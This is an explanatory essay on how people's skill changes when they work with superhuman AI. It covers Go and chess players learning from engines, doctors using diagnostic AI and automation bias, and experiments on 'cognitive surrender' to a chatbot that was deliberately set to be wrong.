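A program that outplays everyone can also be used to measure how well people play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free superhuman Go program, to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen. If the chance was 49 percent after the player's move and 52 percent after KataGo's, the player's move was three percentage points worse.

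The quality of Go players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to improve after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017, Scientific American reported. It had stayed level even though international tournaments, online play and large databases of games all arrived during that period.

The researchers measured novelty by how early in a game a player departed from every earlier recorded game. After 2016, these departures came sooner. Before AlphaGo, new moves had been worse on average than familiar ones, but afterwards novelty was associated with higher decision quality. Players may have grown bolder because they could use a program to check the same evening whether an idea worked. But a move that is new to the record of human games may be one the player recently learned from a program, so the novelty score can't distinguish invention from early copying.

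Choi and colleagues used another program, Leela Zero, to score 749,190 moves played from 2015 to 2019, focusing on the first thirty moves of each game. Before February 2017, a professional's average move lowered the player's winning probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent.

The date matters because that is when Leela, the first publicly available program stronger than the best professionals, was released. For almost a year after Lee's defeat, players could study AlphaGo's games but had no comparable program to use themselves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise found that access to an AI's reasoning seems to improve human play, while seeing only its moves may not help much. Leela's successors showed several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each,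 and the likely replies.

Choi and colleagues had no record of who used the programs and no group of players without access. The nearest thing to a control group is Go players who had no access to the new programs while serving in the South Korean army. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that these players didn't improve significantly during their service, while their peers outside the army did.

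Game results provide some evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on a program's ratings, which may favour people who have learned to imitate programs. Players under 27 won 53.1 percent of their games against older players before the programs arrived and 58.5 percent afterwards, and the younger players' moves had also improved the most. Weaker professionals gained slightly more than the strongest, with the gap to the program narrowing by up to 49 percent in the lowest ranks and up to 45 percent in the top tenth.

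*AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* studied professional players of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It found that AI narrowed differences in ability among players of the same age, but it also linked the spread of AI to earlier retirement.

### Memorising and understanding

Some of the improvement is surely memorisation. It was largest in the opening, which players can prepare at home, and they became more likely to play the exact move the program ranked first. Fanatical Futurist reported that many professionals say the first 50 moves of a game often match AI's suggestions.

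Memorization can't explain all of the improvement, because by the middle of a game of Go the position is almost always new. Shin and colleagues found that moves that differed from the program's choice also improved. In the games Choi and colleagues studied, the number of serious errors, moves that lowered a player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, fell by about a third, and the worst mistake in a game became about a fifth smaller.

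In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals had changed how they handle these later stages. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point on the board, placed an extra stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas shifted together in the prediction. They call the resulting score strategic tension. It is high when many areas depend on one another and a single move can affect several fights at once.

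Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since settled at a high level, close to that of the programs. Modern professionals leave more fights unresolved than their predecessors did. General skill doesn't explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners produce a lot of it by accident, in crowded local fights.

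AI doesn't fully explain the rise either. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but these played far below professional level, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in move quality after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone. Online play is at least as plausible a cause, because Beheim found that openings had been changing faster since the internet arrived. AlphaGo and its successors probably sped up a shift that had already begun.

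Professionals still find this style hard to sustain. In games that remained close, they lost more than three points on 4.4 percent of moves, compared with 2.1 percent for a mixed group of tournament programs. They made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves, but the rate approached 15 percent around moves 170 to 190. Fatigue and short time limits may contribute, but one would also expect this pattern from people who have learned a great deal from a machine and then have to play without it.

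### Whether openings became more alike

Go players have spent centuries working out standard corner sequences that give both sides a fair share. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight moves in each corner across professional games from 2003 to 2021. For fifteen years, the four most common sequences made up 8 to 13 percent of play. Soon after the release of the Go program Leela, the top four made up 37 percent. The most popular sequence after the release rose from almost zero to 18.7 percent. A standard index of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from 200 equally common sequences to 20.

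The best players converged most on the same sequences. In 2021, ten sequences accounted for 66.8 percent of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because the programs' recommendations come without explanations, it takes an expert to understand a recommended sequence well enough to play on from it. Weaker players improved more overall, perhaps because they had more mistakes to correct.

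Beheim reached a less alarming conclusion from 118,348 Go games played between 1600 and 2024. The variety of opening moves was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo played Lee, as the world's players merged into a few large communities. The programs brought a moderate recovery in variety and a burst of change that peaked in 2018 and soon faded. Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves, so both findings can be right. Players begin in the same places as before but have narrowed what they do next in each corner.

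Convergence isn't bad in itself. The new corner sequences are measurably fairer to both sides than the old ones. Players also spend less time on them in matches and more on the later stages, where no program can prepare them. In Raz's terms, a player who wants to win will act on that reason better by following the program's opening advice than by trusting her own taste.

But people don't play only to win. Beheim points out that the programs recommend moves without regard to elegance or excitement, which used to influence professionals' choices. Professionals also used to replay a finished game together and argue about its turning point. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, said in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that these discussions had become "almost meaningless", because the program shows how much each move hurt the player's position. He also called its help with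 his training limitless. Players have become better at Go while giving up some of their say in what counts as good play.

### Positions that defeat KataGo

Superhuman Go programs also have a weakness that ordinary play had not exposed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo kept playing as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran ten million steps of search before each move.

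One member of the team, an amateur who knew the game well, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against various superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the attacking program, once retrained, won 65 percent of games against a repaired version of KataGo from December 2023. The developers added more examples in February 2024. Another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring, then won 56 percent of games against the version from May, even when KataGo searched deeply before every move. The original attack had won more often against an unrepaired KataGo, so the repairs helped, but as of 2024 they had not removed the weakness. The researchers judged all these positions easy for a human to play correctly.

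A machine can be far stronger than any person on average and still make mistakes that a competent amateur can see. Its rating comes mostly from games against opponents who were trying to play well, so the rating is weak evidence of how the machine will do against an opponent looking for the one situation it handles badly. This limits what a good track record can justify. A Go student can reasonably follow KataGo's advice in an ordinary game, but someone relying on a similar system to guard a bank, where the opponents choose the situations, would need more evidence than its record against average thieves.

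The human contribution was modest, though. Another program found the flaw, and people saw how simple it was only afterwards. Even then, they could see it only if they knew enough Go to tell that the ring was in danger.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Players who study with an engine usually get moves and numerical evaluations, and have to work out the ideas behind them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract the ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had mastered chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal workings for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts not found in human play, then picked positions that illustrated each concept well.

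Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. With so few players, the result shows only that such teaching is possible. Some of the gain could have come from practice with an unfamiliar type of puzzle, and solving puzzles better may not lead to winning more games.

The result is still encouraging because it suggests that some superhuman knowledge is unfamiliar to people but learnable. It also offers an alternative to deference, since a grandmaster who understands why AlphaZero gives up a pawn can decide when to do the same and notice when the idea doesn't fit. But the researchers looked for concepts that could be taught, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

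### Human-computer chess teams

For a while, chess players could also stay involved in the best play by teaming up with engines. Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, played a match in 1998 in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at choosing which positions to give the engines and at deciding between engines that disagreed. This was close to the partnership Licklider had proposed.

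As engines improved, people had less and less to add to their play, and tournaments that paired people with engines lost most of their appeal. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines, survives, but at the highest level nearly every game is a draw. The evidence on people playing with engines comes from a handful of tournaments and the experience of players, so it is much weaker than the evidence on move quality in Go.

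A hypothetical example shows the reason for the decline. Suppose an engine finds the best move in 98 positions out of 100, and a grandmaster disagrees with it in ten, including the two where it is wrong. If he overrules it all ten times, he corrects two mistakes and introduces eight. He helps only if he can tell when the engine is wrong, which gets harder as its remaining mistakes become subtler. A person who knew about KataGo's weakness with rings could still improve on its play in that situation, but a general rule that a human decides the moves would make the team worse.

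### Why games are a favourable case

Go professionals have kept their skill, and by most measures improved it, after ten years with machines they can't beat. Several features of games made this easier. The rules don't change, so what a player learns from a program stays true. Everyone agrees on what winning means, and a program can score any move within seconds. A student who doubts the program's advice can play it out on the board and see what happens. By contrast, a mathematician reading a long machine-made proof may know that every step is valid and still not know what to learn from it.

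The most important feature is probably that players must compete alone. Professional Go forbids using the programs during a match, so players benefit only from what they have learned beforehand. This gives them a strong reason to keep practising, and each tournament tests whether they can still play well unaided. The ban serves the same purpose as the "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues recommend for organisations, except that players accept it willingly because unaided play is the point of the contest.

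Few other jobs have that protection. People watch a Go match to find out what Shin Jin-seo can do, so a perfect game by a machine would be no substitute. A patient wants the right diagnosis and doesn't much care who made it. A hospital therefore has little reason to keep a better tool from its doctors, even if they slowly lose the ability to work without it.

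## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits long before hospitals had AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Her main examples were industrial plants whose designers considered human operators unreliable and automated whatever they could. This left the operators with the tasks nobody had worked out how to automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

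Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who adjusts a process by hand every day makes a few smooth changes, while one who has only watched for a year overshoots and then can't easily tell whether the fault or his own corrections are making the plant swing. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than a normal day. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

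Watching is hard too, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge's most troubling point is that engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then give the operator the "impossible task" of checking that its decisions are acceptable.

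Doctors who use AI to read scans are better off than plant operators in one respect, because they usually still look at the scans themselves and so get some practice. But a missed tumour may not be discovered for years, and then perhaps at another hospital, whereas a plant failure eventually becomes obvious. Bainbridge thought that an operator's knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and doctors who search for early cancers get little feedback on what they miss.

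### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without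 AI fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop could be small or large. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The centres also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors might have found fewer growths because they were busier and more tired. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed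 their habits instead. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they can't tell whether anyone hurried. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest drops, which could partly be because chance had raised their earlier rates.

Surprisingly, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, lower than the same doctors had managed without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be chance. Since AI helped doctors in randomised trials, something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that the trials compared AI with doctors whose unaided work had already declined, and so exaggerated its benefit. Their data can't separate these explanations. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind,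 hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. If the doctors did get worse, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. After AI was removed, it was 36.3 percent, not significantly different from the starting rate. Among the experienced doctors, it stayed close to 27 or 28 percent throughout.

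Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. A loss of vigilance might therefore be real but temporary. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it, and a doctor who ignores the AI's boxes has no reason to stop searching. The less experienced Norwegians did benefit, but an average of about 17 months separated their first phase from their last, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

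A Japanese hospital is a closer comparison with Poland because it installed AI in only half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients there and found no decline over three years in detection without AI. Doctors with high detection rates improved. Pedersen and colleagues object, as they do to their own trial, that three years of practice might conceal some deskilling. Together, the studies make lasting deskilling in colonoscopy look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested, though a short-lived loss of attention remains quite possible.

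Patients may still gain overall. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, which found that AI raised detection for doctors of every skill level. But many of the extra adenomas detected are tiny. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* adds that doctors using AI remove 11 to 39 percent more polyps that are not precancerous, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI leads to fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

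### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

Deskilling takes time, but automation bias can affect a doctor on the first day of using AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI, though no real AI was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

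| Experience of radiologist | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, though still less than half the time. The beginners were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a scan was.

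The beginners scored about 80 percent when the AI's suggestions were correct and 20 percent when they were wrong. Some of that gap may come from correct suggestions raising their scores. The experiment can't show how much because, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, the radiologists never rated the scans without suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use would be. The experiment therefore shows that experts are susceptible to bad advice, but gives little evidence of how often they follow it at work.

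Taib, Partridge and colleagues did include unaided readings in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In 14 of the cases, the AI had missed a cancer. On those, the readers caught a median of 71 percent of the cancers without AI and 39 percent with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they looked around slightly less with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change seems too small to account for the whole drop. Perhaps some readers looked straight at a cancer but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

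False alarms did less harm. With AI, the readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy scans it had wrongly marked, compared with 21 percent without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a study of nine readers looking for weak spots in the brain's arteries, found that false alarms mainly affected inexperienced readers. They called 63 percent of the cases with false alarms unremarkable without AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable either way. A reader can check a false alarm by examining the marked spot, but has to search the whole image to find something the AI missed.

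Training might help doctors, but it doesn't fully protect them from an AI's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received its normal advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert. Doctors may therefore be no more gullible with machines than with senior colleagues, but one AI system can give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals at once.

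### The Swedish screening trial

Unlike these experiments, the much larger MASAI trial tested AI in real screening. In Sweden's programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

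Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 on interval cancers, those found between screenings. Sánchez gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The 12 percent reduction in AusDoc's headline could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, but the trial did establish that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5 percent in both groups, and the effect on deaths is not yet known.

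These results are consistent with the experiments on automation bias. Some radiologists in the trial may well have missed cancers because the AI missed them first, but the totals already include any such losses, and the gains outweighed them. Experiments that include many wrong suggestions can reveal the bias, and a trial like MASAI measures its net effect at the error rate of a real system.

Sweden's radiologists learned to read mammograms before AI did much of the work. As Bainbridge would have recognised, the trial therefore can't show whether radiologists trained with AI from the start would do as well.

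### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The AI in the Swedish trial pointed doctors to suspicious scans, whereas Microsoft's MAI-DxO works out the diagnosis itself. Microsoft presents it as a step towards medical superintelligence. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20 percent for a group of 21 doctors. But the doctors were generalists working without textbooks, search engines or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the test had taken away the core resources of modern practice.

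The cases were also unlike a generalist's usual work. Journals publish hard cases partly because they are unusual, and a generalist who saw one would normally refer the patient to a specialist. A fairer comparison would let the physicians look things up and include the ordinary complaints that account for most clinic visits.

Still, there is evidence beyond Microsoft's test that an AI can diagnose better than doctors. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases.

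### When a doctor and an AI do better together

If an AI diagnoses better than a doctor, one might expect the two together to outperform either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this expectation in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. They compared the performance of a person working with an AI to that of the person alone, and to that of whichever of the two was stronger alone.

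On average, human-AI pairs clearly outperformed the person alone but did worse than the stronger partner alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. When the person was stronger, adding the AI improved performance by about 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, adding a person worsened it by about 0.54.

Two of the experiments show the pattern. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. This is probably because people who know a subject well can also tell when to trust the AI. People who did little better than guess on the hotel reviews had no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

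In a later trial that fits this pattern, 50 physicians diagnosed six written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to Sánchez, their median scores were 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial was small and didn't measure why the physicians gained so little, but they evidently rejected a good deal of correct advice or failed to draw it out. Doctors can therefore lose accuracy by trusting themselves too much, as well as through automation bias.

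Changing how a system presents its answers isn't an obvious fix either. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the radiologists' society, that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well the pairs performed. In nearly all the experiments they averaged, however, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Very few divided the work in advance, as the Swedish trial did when it used the AI's score to decide how many radiologists should read a scan. That trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on it, but the division of labour clearly worked better than two radiologists without AI.

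### Oversight by the weaker party

Once an AI is the better diagnostician, a doctor's power to overrule it, which hospitals usually treat as a safeguard, lowers accuracy on average unless she can tell its mistakes from her own. The same thing happened when grandmasters overruled chess engines. If she almost always agrees with the AI, she adds little beyond formal approval. A legal duty to keep a doctor in charge doesn't solve this, because it doesn't make her able to spot the AI's errors.

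A better arrangement is for the doctor to reach her own view first. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises young radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and to write down every disagreement. The British experiment is the best evidence for this. Readers working unaided caught 71 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed. A reader weaker than the AI can therefore still add a great deal if her mistakes differ from the AI's, but seeing its output first removed nearly half of that benefit.

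Suppose an AI misses one cancer in five and an unaided radiologist misses one in four. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one cancer in twenty. In practice they would both miss more than that, because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see, and the pair would also raise more false alarms. Their disagreements would have to be settled too, but in medicine a further test can often do that, even when the AI is more capable than the doctor. The main objection is the extra work, since two full readings of every scan would give up most of the 44 percent saving in reading work in Sweden. The Swedish design also assigned its second human reader to scans the AI had scored as suspicious, but the cancers the AI misses are more likely to be in scans it scored low. A hospital with time for only a few independent readings might do well to use some of them on low-scored scans.

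Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skill doctors need to make independent readings. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if managers rejected that idea. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

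But the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the fall was real, days without AI are not enough to maintain doctors' skill. Doctors may also need to learn what they missed, which they could do by practising on recorded examinations for which the correct findings are already known. Using recordings would spare patients the worse examination they may get on a day without AI.

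Van de Sande and colleagues also say that losing some of the skill isn't necessarily bad. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it would need when the AI is absent or misleading. This seems right. If the AI is reliably better at spotting polyps and a backup is available, the doctor has lost little, like a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars.

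Doctors could also keep the cases on which nobody has tested the system, such as patients with inflammatory bowel disease. The Polish and Japanese studies excluded these patients. Pedersen and colleagues included them, but warn that their abnormal tissue can look different and that the AI's training may not have covered it. It makes sense for a doctor to lead in these cases even if the AI is better on ordinary patients. But they are also difficult for doctors, and Bainbridge observed that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A doctor who saw only unusual bowels would soon lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like.

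Hospitals also can't assume that doctors will notice when a system performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Each doctor had seen only a few alerts at a time, and a single false alarm doesn't prove that a model is bad. To find such a failure, someone has to compare the system's output with what happened to thousands of patients. That is possible within days for sepsis, but a cancer that a screening system missed may not be found until the woman's next mammogram two years later.

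## Experiments on reasoning and learning with a chatbot

A doctor who uses diagnostic AI seldom knows at the time which of its answers are wrong. Experimenters can choose which answers will be wrong and count how often people notice the errors. They can also take the AI away afterwards and test what its users have learned.

### Reasoning with a chatbot that is wrong on purpose

Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Psychologists have long distinguished fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done by a machine. In cognitive surrender, System 3 overrides the other two.

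To test the idea, they adapted seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In a similar question, a sandwich and a drink cost $5.50 together, and the sandwich costs $5 more than the drink. How much is the drink? Fifty cents comes to mind first, but the answer is 25 cents.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered the questions in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each question, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. Either way, it sounded confident and added a short explanation.

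People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they accepted 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. They got 71.0 percent of the questions right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8 percent for people who worked alone. Like the British mammogram readers, they did worse with bad advice than with no advice.

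The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones intuition suggests, so many people who accepted them would have made the same mistakes without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of harm. The experiment also recorded only people's answers, not how they reached them, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing was counted as having surrendered, as was someone who pasted the answer in without reading it.

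Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a separate experiment with a similar result, found that advice had this effect even when it was wrong and participants had a reason to be accurate.

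In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test accepted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the chatbot was wrong, apparently because they opened the chat less often. Once they had opened it, they were about as likely as anyone else to accept what it told them. People who trusted AI more opened the chat more and accepted more of its mistakes. Trust was the most consistent of these predictors. In the second experiment it still predicted who followed the chatbot, and intelligence did not. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people to distrust AI would help.

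The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent on questions without the chatbot. Under the time limit, regular users of the chatbot got 71.3 percent right when the chatbot was correct, far more than people working alone with no limit, and 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

### Paying people to be right

In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. Some of them received 20 cents and a ticket in a 20-dollar lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones.

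| Questions answered correctly | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| With access, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| With access, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce surrender without ending it. People given both rejected wrong answers more often, but the table shows no sign that wrong answers lowered their scores any less. When the chatbot was wrong, the control group scored about 12 points lower than when working alone, and the paid group scored about 19 points lower. The difference between these drops could be chance, because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. People who try harder solve more of the problems themselves, so a wrong answer from the chatbot can lower their scores more.

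The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. People learned from the feedback within seconds that the chatbot had misled them, but hardly anyone gets such feedback in ordinary life. A tenant who gives up a deposit on a chatbot's advice may never find out that the advice was wrong.

Together with a small online replication, the experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2 percent of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1 percent of the time. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described the experiments as a clean demonstration of the phenomenon, not a complete account of how people use AI. The questions were logic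 puzzles with one right answer, which are very different from personal questions such as whether to leave a husband.

### When following the chatbot pays

The first experiment's results allow a rough calculation of how reliable a chatbot has to be before people are better off with it. Let q be the share of questions it answers correctly. Access adds about 25 points on those questions and costs about 15 on the rest, so the average change in a person's score is

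25q − 15(1 − q) = 40q − 15.

This is positive once q is above 37.5 percent, so a chatbot that is wrong more often than right can still help on average. The people in the experiment gained about 5 points with a chatbot that was right half the time. With one that is right 99 percent of the time, the gain is nearly 25 points.

The threshold is low partly because people found the questions hard. If they had copied every answer, their score would have equaled the chatbot's accuracy, q, and the chatbot would have needed to beat their own 45.8 percent. They did better than that because they rejected more wrong answers than right ones, and perhaps because they opened the chat mainly on questions they would have failed anyway. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 53 percent for the people in the third experiment who were paid and given feedback.

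The 25-point gain and 15-point loss measure the effect of having access to the chatbot, whether or not people consulted it. If access made no difference on questions where people left the chat closed, the effect of consulting it was nearly twice as large in both directions, and the threshold stays at about 37 percent. The calculation also assumes that the gain and loss do not depend on q, and that people still choose when to consult the chatbot. Someone who had to consult it on every question might gain less.

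A second calculation shows that if people keep rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates, a smaller share of their rejections is justified when the chatbot is more accurate. Suppose they reject 20 percent of wrong answers and 7 percent of right ones, roughly as in the first experiment. If the chatbot is right half the time, then among 10,000 answers they reject 1,000 of the 5,000 wrong ones and 350 of the 5,000 right ones, so about 74 percent of their rejections are justified. If it is right 99 percent of the time, only 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, and people reject 20 of those and accept the other 80. They also reject 693 of the 9,900 right ones, so only about 3 percent of their rejections are justified.

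This calculation again assumes that rejection rates stay fixed and that people consult the chatbot when they choose to. Someone who has seen a chatbot be right a hundred times in a row will probably reject fewer of its answers, right and wrong. Rejecting fewer right answers would raise the share of rejections that are justified. But for that share to reach half at 99 percent accuracy, people could reject only about one right answer in 500 while still rejecting a fifth of the wrong ones. The people who were paid and corrected after every question rejected 42 percent of wrong answers and about 8 percent of right ones. At those rates, only about 5 percent of their rejections would be justified if the chatbot were 99 percent accurate.

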